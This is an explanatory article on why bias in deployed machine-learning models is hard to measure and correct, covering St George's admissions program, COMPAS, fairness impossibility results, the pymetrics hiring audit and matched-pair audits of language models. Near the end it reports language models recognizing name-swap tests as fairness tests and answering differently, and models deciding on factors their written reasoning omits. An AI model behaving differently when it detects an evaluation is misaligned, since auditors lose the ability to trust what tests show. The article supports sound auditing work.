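# Why bias in a deployed machine-learning system is hard to correct: opaque models, and factors that are both predictive and unfair

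## Learned models, group differences and the meaning of a post hoc fix

Banks and employers use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan or an interview. A model can be right most of the time and still turn down one group of people much more often than another. The people responsible often discover this only once the model is in use. They then have to find out where the difference comes from, judge whether it is unfair, and change the model without ruining it. This is hard because they can't get a readable reason from many models for why a particular person was rejected, and because the information that makes a model accurate is often the same information that separates men from women, or one ethnic group from another.

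### How a model gets rules that nobody wrote

A conventional computer program follows rules that a person wrote. A lender's program might refuse anyone with more than two missed payments because a manager chose that limit. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through past cases.

Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 old loans. The records contain facts the lender knew about each borrower at the time, such as income, years in the current job and missed payments, which are called features. They also show whether the borrower repaid, which is called the label. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. The computer runs the old cases through the function, compares each result with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the average error. It repeats this many thousands of times.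 In symbols, if x stands for a borrower's features, y for the label and w for the weights, the goal of training is to find the w that minimizes the average of L(f(x, w), y) over all the past cases, where L is a penalty that grows as the function's output f(x, w) moves away from the label.

The trained function gives each new applicant a score, here an estimated probability of repayment. The lender picks a threshold, say 0.8, and accepts everyone who scores above it.

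People still choose the records, the features, the label and the threshold. The label deserves particular suspicion because it may differ from what people care about. An employer who wants good workers, for example, may only have managers' ratings of past workers. But nobody chooses how heavily a missed payment counts against a long spell in one job, or how the two interact. Training sets those weights by minimizing error, and it treats every regularity in the records alike. If the label is a past human decision, and the people who made it marked women down, then marking women down reduces the error, so training will move the weights that way.

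### When a difference between groups is discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. In US employment law, these include race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information, according to the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued by the Department of Justice and other federal agencies. A proxy is a different feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Surname is an obvious proxy, and years of programming experience is a less obvious one. Experience gives an employer relevant information about a candidate for a programming job, but it also correlates with sex because boys have tended to start programming earlier.

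US law distinguishes discrimination in how someone reaches a decision from discrimination in how decisions affect different groups. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The second, disparate impact, means using a neutral-looking practice that burdens one group without sufficient justification, and the law has its own tests for what counts as a justification. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, summarizes disparate treatment as "formal" and "intentional" and disparate impact as "unjustified" and "avoidable".

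The word "bias" obscures these distinctions. Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts unjust, inaccurate and merely disparate results under a single definition, which fairly reflects common usage. Anyone who has to repair a model needs to separate two meanings. Descriptive bias is a systematic difference in a model's outputs between groups. It is a fact, and anyone who has the outputs and knows each person's group can compute it, though different measures can give conflicting results. Unjust discrimination is a moral or legal judgment about how the difference arises and how it affects people.

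Group differences in a model's results and unfair treatment can each occur without the other. A model that refers patients for breast screening will refer almost only women, which is not generally considered unfair to men. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a less comfortable example, in which a hiring or credit model's results correlate with sex because sex correlates with education, and education is relevant to the task. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on facts about the job and access to education that the model's outputs do not contain. Ferrara also describes the reverse case, in which a model favors a group through one feature and penalizes it through another, so that the effects cancel and acceptance rates are equal. Individuals are still treated differently according to their group, although there is no gap to measure.

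Birhane reports that some scholars object to the phrase "algorithmic bias" because it is so abstract that it makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical side effect, and because it draws attention away from the institutions that deploy the systems. This is a good argument against treating a measured gap as the whole problem, but a much weaker one for no longer measuring, since those institutions are usually content to have nobody measure anything.

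### Three sources of opacity

*Public Constitutional AI* follows the legal scholar Simon Chesterman in distinguishing three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy that protects an owner's investment, as when a lender knows why it rejected an applicant but declines to say. The second is complexity that takes special skills to understand, so an applicant without training may be unable to read the file even if the lender hands over everything. The third is inherent in some learning methods, and here the file may contain nothing that any person could read as a reason.

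Disclosure removes opacity that comes from secrecy, more or less by definition. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls this opacity "shallow" because the institution could find out the reasons for its decisions if it wanted to, and only the affected person is kept from knowing them. Firms and public bodies usually defend secrecy by saying that the model is a trade secret or that applicants would game it if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that regulators should not take either defense at face value, since secrecy also hides careless or self-serving design. They add that an institution can disclose its model to a regulator without publishing it for competitors to see.

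When the obstacle is a lack of expertise, disclosure helps only if it reaches someone who can understand the material. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) notes that governments and judges can address this practical problem by calling in experts.

The scale and form of the learned function also make a model opaque. A neural network, the most common type of large model, passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations, each with its own weights. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes the opacity partly to the number of weights and connections. It also points out that the system has set part of its own program, so people may not know which elements of the result came from human instructions and which from statistical patterns in the data. More patience would not fix this second problem. An expert who is given the weights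 learns little from them, and the Department of Justice and its partner agencies have acknowledged that the developer may understand the system no better.

Researchers disagree about how much opacity matters. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats it as a lasting property of large models, intrinsic to their mathematics. Cofone and Strandburg think that people exaggerate the problem. They point out that developers choose how opaque a model to use, and that a more readable one often performs nearly as well. Even when a model is unreadable, its developer can disclose its objective, training data and error rates for each group. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that to know why a model's rules are what they are, one has to look at how people developed it as well as at the model itself.

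These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Error rates and training records can show a regulator that a model is biased and may suggest how it became so. But they do not show which combination of features lowered a particular woman's score, which someone trying to repair the model will often want to know. The claim about performance probably also depends on the data, and is easier to believe for a loan file with thirty columns than for photographs or free text.

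### A program that investigators could read

An admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London shows what an investigation looks like when people can read the system's rules. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began to automate the first sift of applications. This stage mattered most because, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written forms alone and made offers to roughly 70% of those it interviewed. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote a program to imitate them, hoping to save work and make the process more consistent.

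*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and that by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr. Burke and Dr. Collier, told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European names. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from two proxies, surname and place of birth.

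Because people had written the rules, the commission could read the penalties directly from them. IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson write that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is 3% of applicants, or 2.4% if there were 2,500, as IEEE Spectrum reports. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Hansard records that four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. Three previously rejected applicants received offers.

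Lowry and Macpherson insisted that the program reproduced the panel's existing bias and introduced none of its own. They also noted that 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so the school that the commission caught, which had written its preferences down, was probably not the worst offender.

The editorial also contains an early example of a factor that is both predictive and unfair. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that some overseas doctors did lack the English that medicine requires, but that rejecting everyone with a foreign name was an inefficient way to exclude them, and the proper remedy was a better language test. St George's could not use even this justification, because applicants who used the standard British form would all have had good English.

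The program's rules were legible, but that alone did not protect applicants, and for years no one outside the school read them. An internal review had already found that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen assured the committee that these rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The commission complained that many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did know failed to report the bias.

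Suppose the school had instead trained a neural network on the panel's past gradings. The network could have matched the panel at least as well, and training would still have favored penalizing women and foreign names, since doing so improves the match. But the network would contain no entry reading "minus 15". The effect of a surname would be spread across many weights that also carry other information, and its size might vary with the applicant's school or the wording of a personal statement. The commission would have lost its most quotable evidence, and the school could no longer have made the easy repair of finding the offending rules and deleting them.

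Even a small learned model can be hard to interpret. In 1998 the computer scientist John MacCormick built a head-tracking program that he later recognized as racially biased. Its model of skin color consisted of 12 numbers, which a computer had set automatically. In an essay published by Fortune (2023), MacCormick presented this as a challenge to readers and conceded that nobody could detect the racism from the numbers alone. Unlike the 15 points in Franglen's table, the numbers had no labels. Some learned models are easier to read. One that adds up a few named features, each multiplied by its own weight, looks much like Franglen's table. Even when a model is illegible, investigators can experiment with it, for instance by submitting the same application under two names and comparing the scores.

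A post hoc fix is any correction that people make after training a model and finding that its outputs discriminate. They can change the inputs, for example by withholding the surname. They can edit the internals by altering the numbers that the network computes between input and score. They can leave the model alone and adjust its outputs by changing the scores or moving the threshold. They can also retrain the model with different cases or a different label, which counts as post hoc when the discovery of a problem prompted it.

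## Measuring the gap: which measure, which groups and at what level

Before anyone can repair a biased model, they need a way to measure its bias. There are several measures, and the same decisions about the same people can look fair on one and badly unfair on another.

### A lender with calibrated scores

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to the lender described earlier. The model sorts them into three score bands. In both groups, the chance of repayment is 0.4 in the low band, 0.7 in the medium band and 0.9 in the high band. However, more of group A is in the high band and more of group B is in the low one. The lender approves everyone in the medium and high bands.

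| Score band | Decision | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (0.4) | Refuse | 200 people, 80 would repay | 500 people, 200 would repay |
| Medium (0.7) | Approve | 300 people, 210 would repay | 300 people, 210 would repay |
| High (0.9) | Approve | 500 people, 450 would repay | 200 people, 180 would repay |
| All | | 1,000 people, 740 would repay | 1,000 people, 590 would repay |

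A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome the model predicts. Here the outcome is repayment, and the base rates are 74% for group A and 59% for group B.

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that the lender approves. It is 80% for group A and 50% for group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 0.625.

The true positive rate is the share approved among people who would repay. The lender approves 660 of these 740 people in group A (89.2%) and 390 of 590 in group B (66.1%), so it turns away about one in nine reliable borrowers from group A and about one in three from group B. The false positive rate is the share approved among people who would not repay, which is 140 of 260 in group A (53.8%) and 110 of 410 in group B (26.8%). A false positive in lending is a loan that the applicant wanted and got, so group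 A does better on this measure too.

Yet the scores are calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same probability of repayment in every group. Applicants from groups A and B who both score 0.7 are equally likely to repay, and the lender treats them identically. Knowing an applicant's group would give a loan officer no reason to adjust the score.

The lender applies the same threshold to everyone, but precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, is 82.5% for group A (660 out of 800) and 78% for group B (390 out of 500). This difference might even suggest that the lender is lenient toward group B, accepting worse risks from it. The difference arises only because most of the approved applicants in group A are in the high band, while most of those in group B are in the medium band.

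The example also shows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which real lenders don't know. A lender can compute selection rates from its own decisions, and precision once the loans come due. But the 700 people it refused have no repayment record with the lender, and both the true and the false positive rate depend on them. The lender could look for those people in other lenders' records, or approve a random sample of low scorers and see who repays, which costs money. This missing data is one reason selection rates are the most common measure in practice, even where people care more about errors.

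### The COMPAS dispute

A disagreement of this kind became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Julia Angwin and three colleagues at the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. Among defendants whom police did not arrest again within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. These defendants were false positives, wrongly marked as dangerous, and a positive prediction here hurts the person who receives it. Among those whom police did arrest again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

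Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores had predictive parity, meaning roughly equal precision for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures support this. Police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who had a medium or high score.

Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an identity that links the base rate p, the precision PPV, the true positive rate TPR and the false positive rate FPR:

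FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The identity follows from counting. A group of N people has TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. By the definition of precision, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the ratio of the two counts equal to this and solving for FPR gives the formula.

For the lender's group A, the base rate term is 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.846, the precision term is 0.175 / 0.825 = 0.212, and the true positive rate is 0.892. Their product is 0.538, the false positive rate found above. For group B the terms are 1.439, 0.282 and 0.661, and the product is 0.268.

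If two groups have different base rates, the first term differs between them. If precision and true positive rates are equal, the false positive rates must then differ, except in the trivial cases where the model produces no false positives or no true positives. In ProPublica's data, police rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, so the first term is about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even with equal precision and true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, compared with the actual 1.9 times.

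In the first version of the paper, in 2016, Chouldechova said this effect explained the gaps that ProPublica had reported, and called COMPAS free of predictive bias in the sense used in educational and psychological testing. But Chouldechova did not conclude that COMPAS was harmless, because whether a calibrated score does harm depends on how and where people use it. If courts give stricter penalties to people with high scores, people who would not have reoffended bear those penalties more often in the group with the higher base rate.

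The label is also a problem because it records arrests rather than offenses. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating how often Black defendants offend. Neither error rates nor calibration can reveal this, because both are measured against the recorded outcome.

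### What the impossibility theorems forbid

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no classifications. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
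- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that all three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

The core of the proof uses the fact that, if scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. If both groups share the same x and y but have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. In the lender example, where scores are calibrated but imperfect, repayers average 0.79 in group A and 0.66 in group B, and non-repayers average 0.60 and 0.49.

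Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also showed that all three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or the predictions are approximately perfect. So a team can't get every gap close to zero if the base rates differ greatly and its model is mediocre.

But the theorems rule out only equality, or near equality, on all the measures at once. They leave plenty of room for improvement. Suppose the lender obtains rent payment records and finds that they divide the low band, in both groups, into 40% of people with a repayment chance of 0.7 and 60% with a chance of 0.2. It now approves the first of these subgroups too. The scores are still calibrated, but much else has moved:

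| | Before: A | Before: B | After: A | After: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 80% | 50% | 88% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 89.2% | 66.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| False positive rate | 53.8% | 26.8% | 63.1% | 41.5% |
| Precision | 82.5% | 78.0% | 81.4% | 75.7% |

The impact ratio rises from 0.625 to 0.795. The gap in true positive rates falls from 23 percentage points to 7, and the gap in false positive rates falls from 27 to under 22. The precision gap widens slightly, from 4.5 points to 5.7, and the lender makes more bad loans and many more good ones. The theorems do not by themselves justify leaving a gap alone.

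A lender can also equalize the measure it considers most important, for instance by giving each group its own threshold, and accept larger gaps on other measures. The choice of measure depends on who is harmed by each kind of error, and the theorems don't determine it.

### The four-fifths rule and the size of the sample

In US employment law, the impact ratio has been the most influential measure. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) in the Code of Federal Regulations, federal agencies generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity large enough to call for a justification. The lender's ratio of 0.625 would be well below that 0.8 threshold, although the guidelines cover jobs, not loans.

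The impact ratio can be close to 1 even when a model rejects one group far more often than another. If the model accepts 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.97, yet it rejects the second group two and a half times as often. When rejections are rare, as with fraud flags, an audit should compare rejection rates too.

A low ratio can also be luck. If an employer interviews three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, and one different decision would reverse it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore follow federal guidance in requiring a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. Their test statistic is

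z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The difference counts as significant when z is at least 1.96. If the groups really had the same chance of selection, a gap that large in either direction would turn up about one time in twenty.

If an audit observes selection rates of 50% and 40%, z just reaches 1.96 with about 190 people in each group. But if those are the true rates, an audit of that size will miss the gap about half the time, because observed rates vary from sample to sample and about half of samples will show a smaller difference. To have an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the auditor needs about 390 people per group. Even then, the observed ratio will fall below the ratio test's threshold of 0.8 only about half the time,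 because the true ratio is exactly 0.8.

Significance tests can miss large gaps when samples are small. If each group has 30 applicants and an employer selects 15 from one, the difference is significant only if the employer selects seven or fewer from the other, a selection-rate ratio of 0.47. "No significant difference" at a small employer is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment. In very large samples, even trivial gaps can be significant. With 20,000 people per group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly, but the gap is too small to count under the four-fifths threshold.

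The rule's legal standing has changed. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers can still be liable for disparate impact because Congress put that liability in the statute, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) had pointed out in July. An article in the National Law Review notes that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method for comparing outcomes, not a legal theory. Employers can keep using the arithmetic regardless of the EEOC's position on the guidelines.

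### Four million applications, position by position

Bommasani and colleagues show how much the measured gap depends on the level of measurement. They studied pymetrics, a vendor whose models screen job applicants by how they play online games. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers are unlikely to consider those further.

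Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, which looks unremarkable and agrees with pymetrics' own earlier research.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling misapplies the standard, which is meant to identify discrimination by a single employer. In their example, a vendor recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet its overall recommendation rates for men and women could be equal.

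So they tested each position separately, and found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.62% of positions and against Asian applicants at 5.32%. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986) and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants (115,317). At the most selected group's rate, the models would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

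The 10.62% is already corrected for the number of tests. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant results by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a stricter standard when there are fewer strong results, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6% (136 of 772 positions). For white applicants, it is 1.9% without the correction and 0.5% with it, so chance does not explain the pattern.

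Grouping positions at an intermediate level, such as occupation, hides adverse impact nearly as much as pooling them all. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation, the ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. Yet in computing and mathematical jobs, where the ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, 16.7% of positions showed adverse impact against them. The researchers recommend that auditors measure each position separately, and note that this may conflict with official guidance on New York City's audit law.

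These gaps appeared even though the games contain no names or other overt signs of race and pymetrics aims to remove bias from every model before use. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven of its models and confirmed that their training included a constraint to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed the models, so they can't say what went wrong. One plausible explanation is that the people a vendor tests a model on differ from those who later apply for a particular job. If so, a model that passes testing before deployment can still produce a gap in use, which only measurement after deployment will detect.

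The study is limited to one vendor with an unusual method. The researchers had no data on how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so they could compute selection rates but not error rates or calibration. They also stress that adverse impact can justify an investigation without proving that an employer broke the law.

Averaging across groups can hide a gap, just as averaging across positions can. Suppose a model accepts 60% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of Black men and 60% of Black women, with equal numbers in each group. Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants are then all accepted at a rate of 50%, and the gap appears only when race and sex are considered together. But every further division shrinks the samples, and a position with 400 applicants may have only a dozen Black women. Auditors have to weigh the risk of averaging a gap away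 against the risk of having too few people to detect it.

Comparing groups at one position also misses what happens to a person who applies repeatedly. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the four decisions were independent and made at the average rejection rate. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Repeated rejection is this common partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days and used 42 of its models for more than one company.

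To see whether better-targeted applications would help, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the simulation limited people to positions related to those they had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

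Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and rejections were close to independent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters made their résumés equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate would get repeated rejections even from human recruiters deciding independently.

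### When nobody recorded the group

All these measures require knowing which group each person belongs to, and that information is often missing. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers did not try to fill in the missing data. They expect their figures to understate the problem, because they could not count affected applicants with no recorded race and had to drop positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave their race. That is probably right for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since employers who allow the question may differ from those who don't.

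The usual alternative is to estimate race. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts from census figures on the racial makeup of people with the applicant's surname. It multiplies each race's share by the fraction of that race's population living in the applicant's neighborhood, then rescales the results to add up to one. The method assumes that within each race, surname and neighborhood are unrelated.

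Errors in the estimates of group membership distort the measured gap. The lender in the earlier example approves 80% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B. If the estimates put a random 20% of each group in the other, the approval rate is 74% for people labeled A and 56% for those labeled B. The impact ratio then appears to be 0.76 instead of 0.625.

Errors that aren't random can instead exaggerate the gap. Suppose the method labels everyone in group A correctly but mistakes 200 people from group B for members of A because they live in richer neighborhoods. If the lender approves 80% of those 200, the 800 people still labeled B have an approval rate of 42.5%, and the ratio appears to be 0.53. An auditor who uses estimated race should therefore check the estimates against a sample of people whose race is known, and see whether the errors are related to the lender's decisions.

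US policy is moving toward collecting less demographic data. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring employers with at least 100 workers to report the race and sex of their staff each year, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports encourage people to assume that any disparity is due to discrimination, and push companies toward illegal quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that discrimination will be harder to prove without the data, and cited a case against a waste company accused of rejecting qualified women as drivers, in which the reports showed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years.

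Lucas is right that a disparity alone doesn't establish discrimination, but that is an argument about how to interpret the figures. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), investigators used the reports mainly to decide where to look and seldom treated them as proof. The reports would not have been enough to audit a hiring model, since they covered employees but not rejected applicants. Companies may still collect such data, and WGAU reports that large ones probably will.

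The European Union has moved the other way, from a more restrictive starting point. Its data protection law generally bars organizations from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. A bank could therefore compare men with women fairly easily, but needed a specific legal ground to compare ethnic groups. The AI Act originally gave such a ground only to providers of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to organizations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The reason given in its preamble is that bias can also arise from how an organization uses a system, and in tools outside the high-risk category, such as some that assess applications for public permits.

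Under Article 4a of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems may process such data only in exceptional cases and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. According to the law firm DLA Piper, this is one of several conditions that must all be met. Europe's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the strict necessity test in a January 2026 opinion, the National Law Review reported. Safeguards carried over from the original Act require organizations to delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This protects the people concerned, but an organization that wants to check a year later whether the gap has returned will have to collect the data again.

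## Finding what drives the gap in a model that cannot be read

The investigators at St George's found the cause of the gap by reading the program. When nobody can read the model, a team has to experiment on it. It can change an input and see whether the decision changes, calculate how much each feature contributed to a score, or test what information the model's internal numbers contain. Each method shows something different, and a team that confuses them can repair the wrong thing.

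### Changing one cue at a time

The simplest experiment is the matched-pair test. It needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. It works like this:

1. Take a set of applications, real or invented, of the kind the model handles in use.
2. Make two copies of each, identical except for one cue to a protected attribute, such as a first name that is common in only one group.
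3. Submit the copies separately and record both decisions.
4. Set aside the pairs in which both copies got the same decision, and count the others by direction.
5. Check whether the decisions flip one way more often than chance would explain.

Suppose a lender runs 2,000 applications through its model twice, once with a group A name and once with a group B name. The decision is the same in 1,910 pairs. In 65 the model approves only the group A copy, and in 25 only the group B copy. A group A name therefore raises the approval rate by (65 − 25) / 2,000, or 2 percentage points. If names only added noise, the 90 pairs with different decisions would split about evenly. McNemar's test, the usual check, gives (65 − 25)² / (65 + 25) = 17.8. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so it is a poor explanation for the uneven split.

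The test isolates a cause because the two copies differ only in the name, whereas two real applicants of different races usually differ in other ways too. But a name can suggest social class or foreign birth as well as race, so a careful test uses many names for each group.

The test detects only the effect of the cue that the investigator changes. For example, the lender that approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B might use a model that ignores names but rewards long employment. The 30-point gap would then arise if people in group B had, on average, spent less time in their current jobs. Changing the names would flip no decisions, because each copy would keep the same employment history. The test would correctly show that names have no effect, but the gap would remain. In legal terms, the test can detect something close to disparate treatment but cannot rule out disparate impact. The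 pymetrics games have no name to change.

An investigator could vary the number of years in the job in the same way and see how much of the gap closes. But employment history also helps predict repayment, so the result would show how the gap arises without showing that the lender should stop using the feature.

Removing names does not remove every cue either, so an auditor who swaps only names would miss bias that comes from other cues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymized résumés designed for Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and gender from hobbies, and résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women.

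### When the test itself affects the answer

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how much care a matched-pair test takes. They used 12 basic profiles in each of three fields (hiring, lending and emergency triage) and submitted each profile under 40 names, five for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. In 40,726 requests, five language models current in 2026 rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four.

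None of the 36 planned comparisons with white applicants was significant after correction for multiple testing. In the hiring decisions, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. To check that their method could find a bias, the researchers added artificial disparities to some of the rankings. They recovered the large ones well but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. The null result is therefore good evidence against large effects of names on these models, but weak evidence against tiny ones.

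They also found that an obvious test can be useless. The models ranked the four candidates equal every time when the profiles were identical and only the names differed, and also when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. Asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, so the ties don't show how they would treat these names in ordinary work. The researchers got usable rankings only by disguising the test. They varied the quality of the profiles and made each race appear equally often at each level of quality. The models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

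List order affected the rankings at least as much as race did. Being listed first improved a ranking by 0.11 of a position, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be chance. A test meant to vary only the name can also easily vary something else. At one point the researchers' data seemed to show a penalty of 0.32 rating points against Black names, but the cause was a subsample in which Black and white names appeared on different applications. When the researchers compared the names on the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01.

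### Searching for biases that nobody thought to test

Testing with matched pairs requires someone to guess which cue matters. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the guessing in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They looked for factors that change a language model's decision without appearing as a reason in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

The pipeline groups the applications by similarity and shows 30 of them to a separate language model, which proposes factors that might influence a decision. For each factor, the pipeline writes one version of an application that strengthens it and one that weakens or removes it. Another model discards factors whose edits change too much else in the application, which eliminated 42% of the candidates. The pipeline then submits the pairs to the model under test in growing batches and applies McNemar's test, with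 a stricter significance threshold because it tests many factors. It drops a factor early if the effect looks very unlikely to reach significance, or if the model under test cites the factor in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

The researchers ran this on seven models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model made yes-or-no decisions on 1,336 résumés from an earlier hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

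| Task | Models with an uncited gender effect | Models with an uncited race or ethnicity effect | Size of these effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1.5 to 6.0 points |
| Admissions | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 points |

The effect sizes are percentage-point differences in acceptance rates. Every gender effect favored women, and every race or ethnicity effect favored the minority group. Many people expect the opposite from a biased hiring tool, and a team that assumed this could easily make the bias worse while trying to correct it. The pipeline also found effects that no demographic checklist would include. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favored Spanish speakers by 4 points for a job whose description mentioned no languages.

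Individual entries are somewhat uncertain because a third of the detected effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and the automatic edits sometimes produce odd applicants, such as a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. The effects' consistent direction across tasks and developers is more convincing than any single entry.

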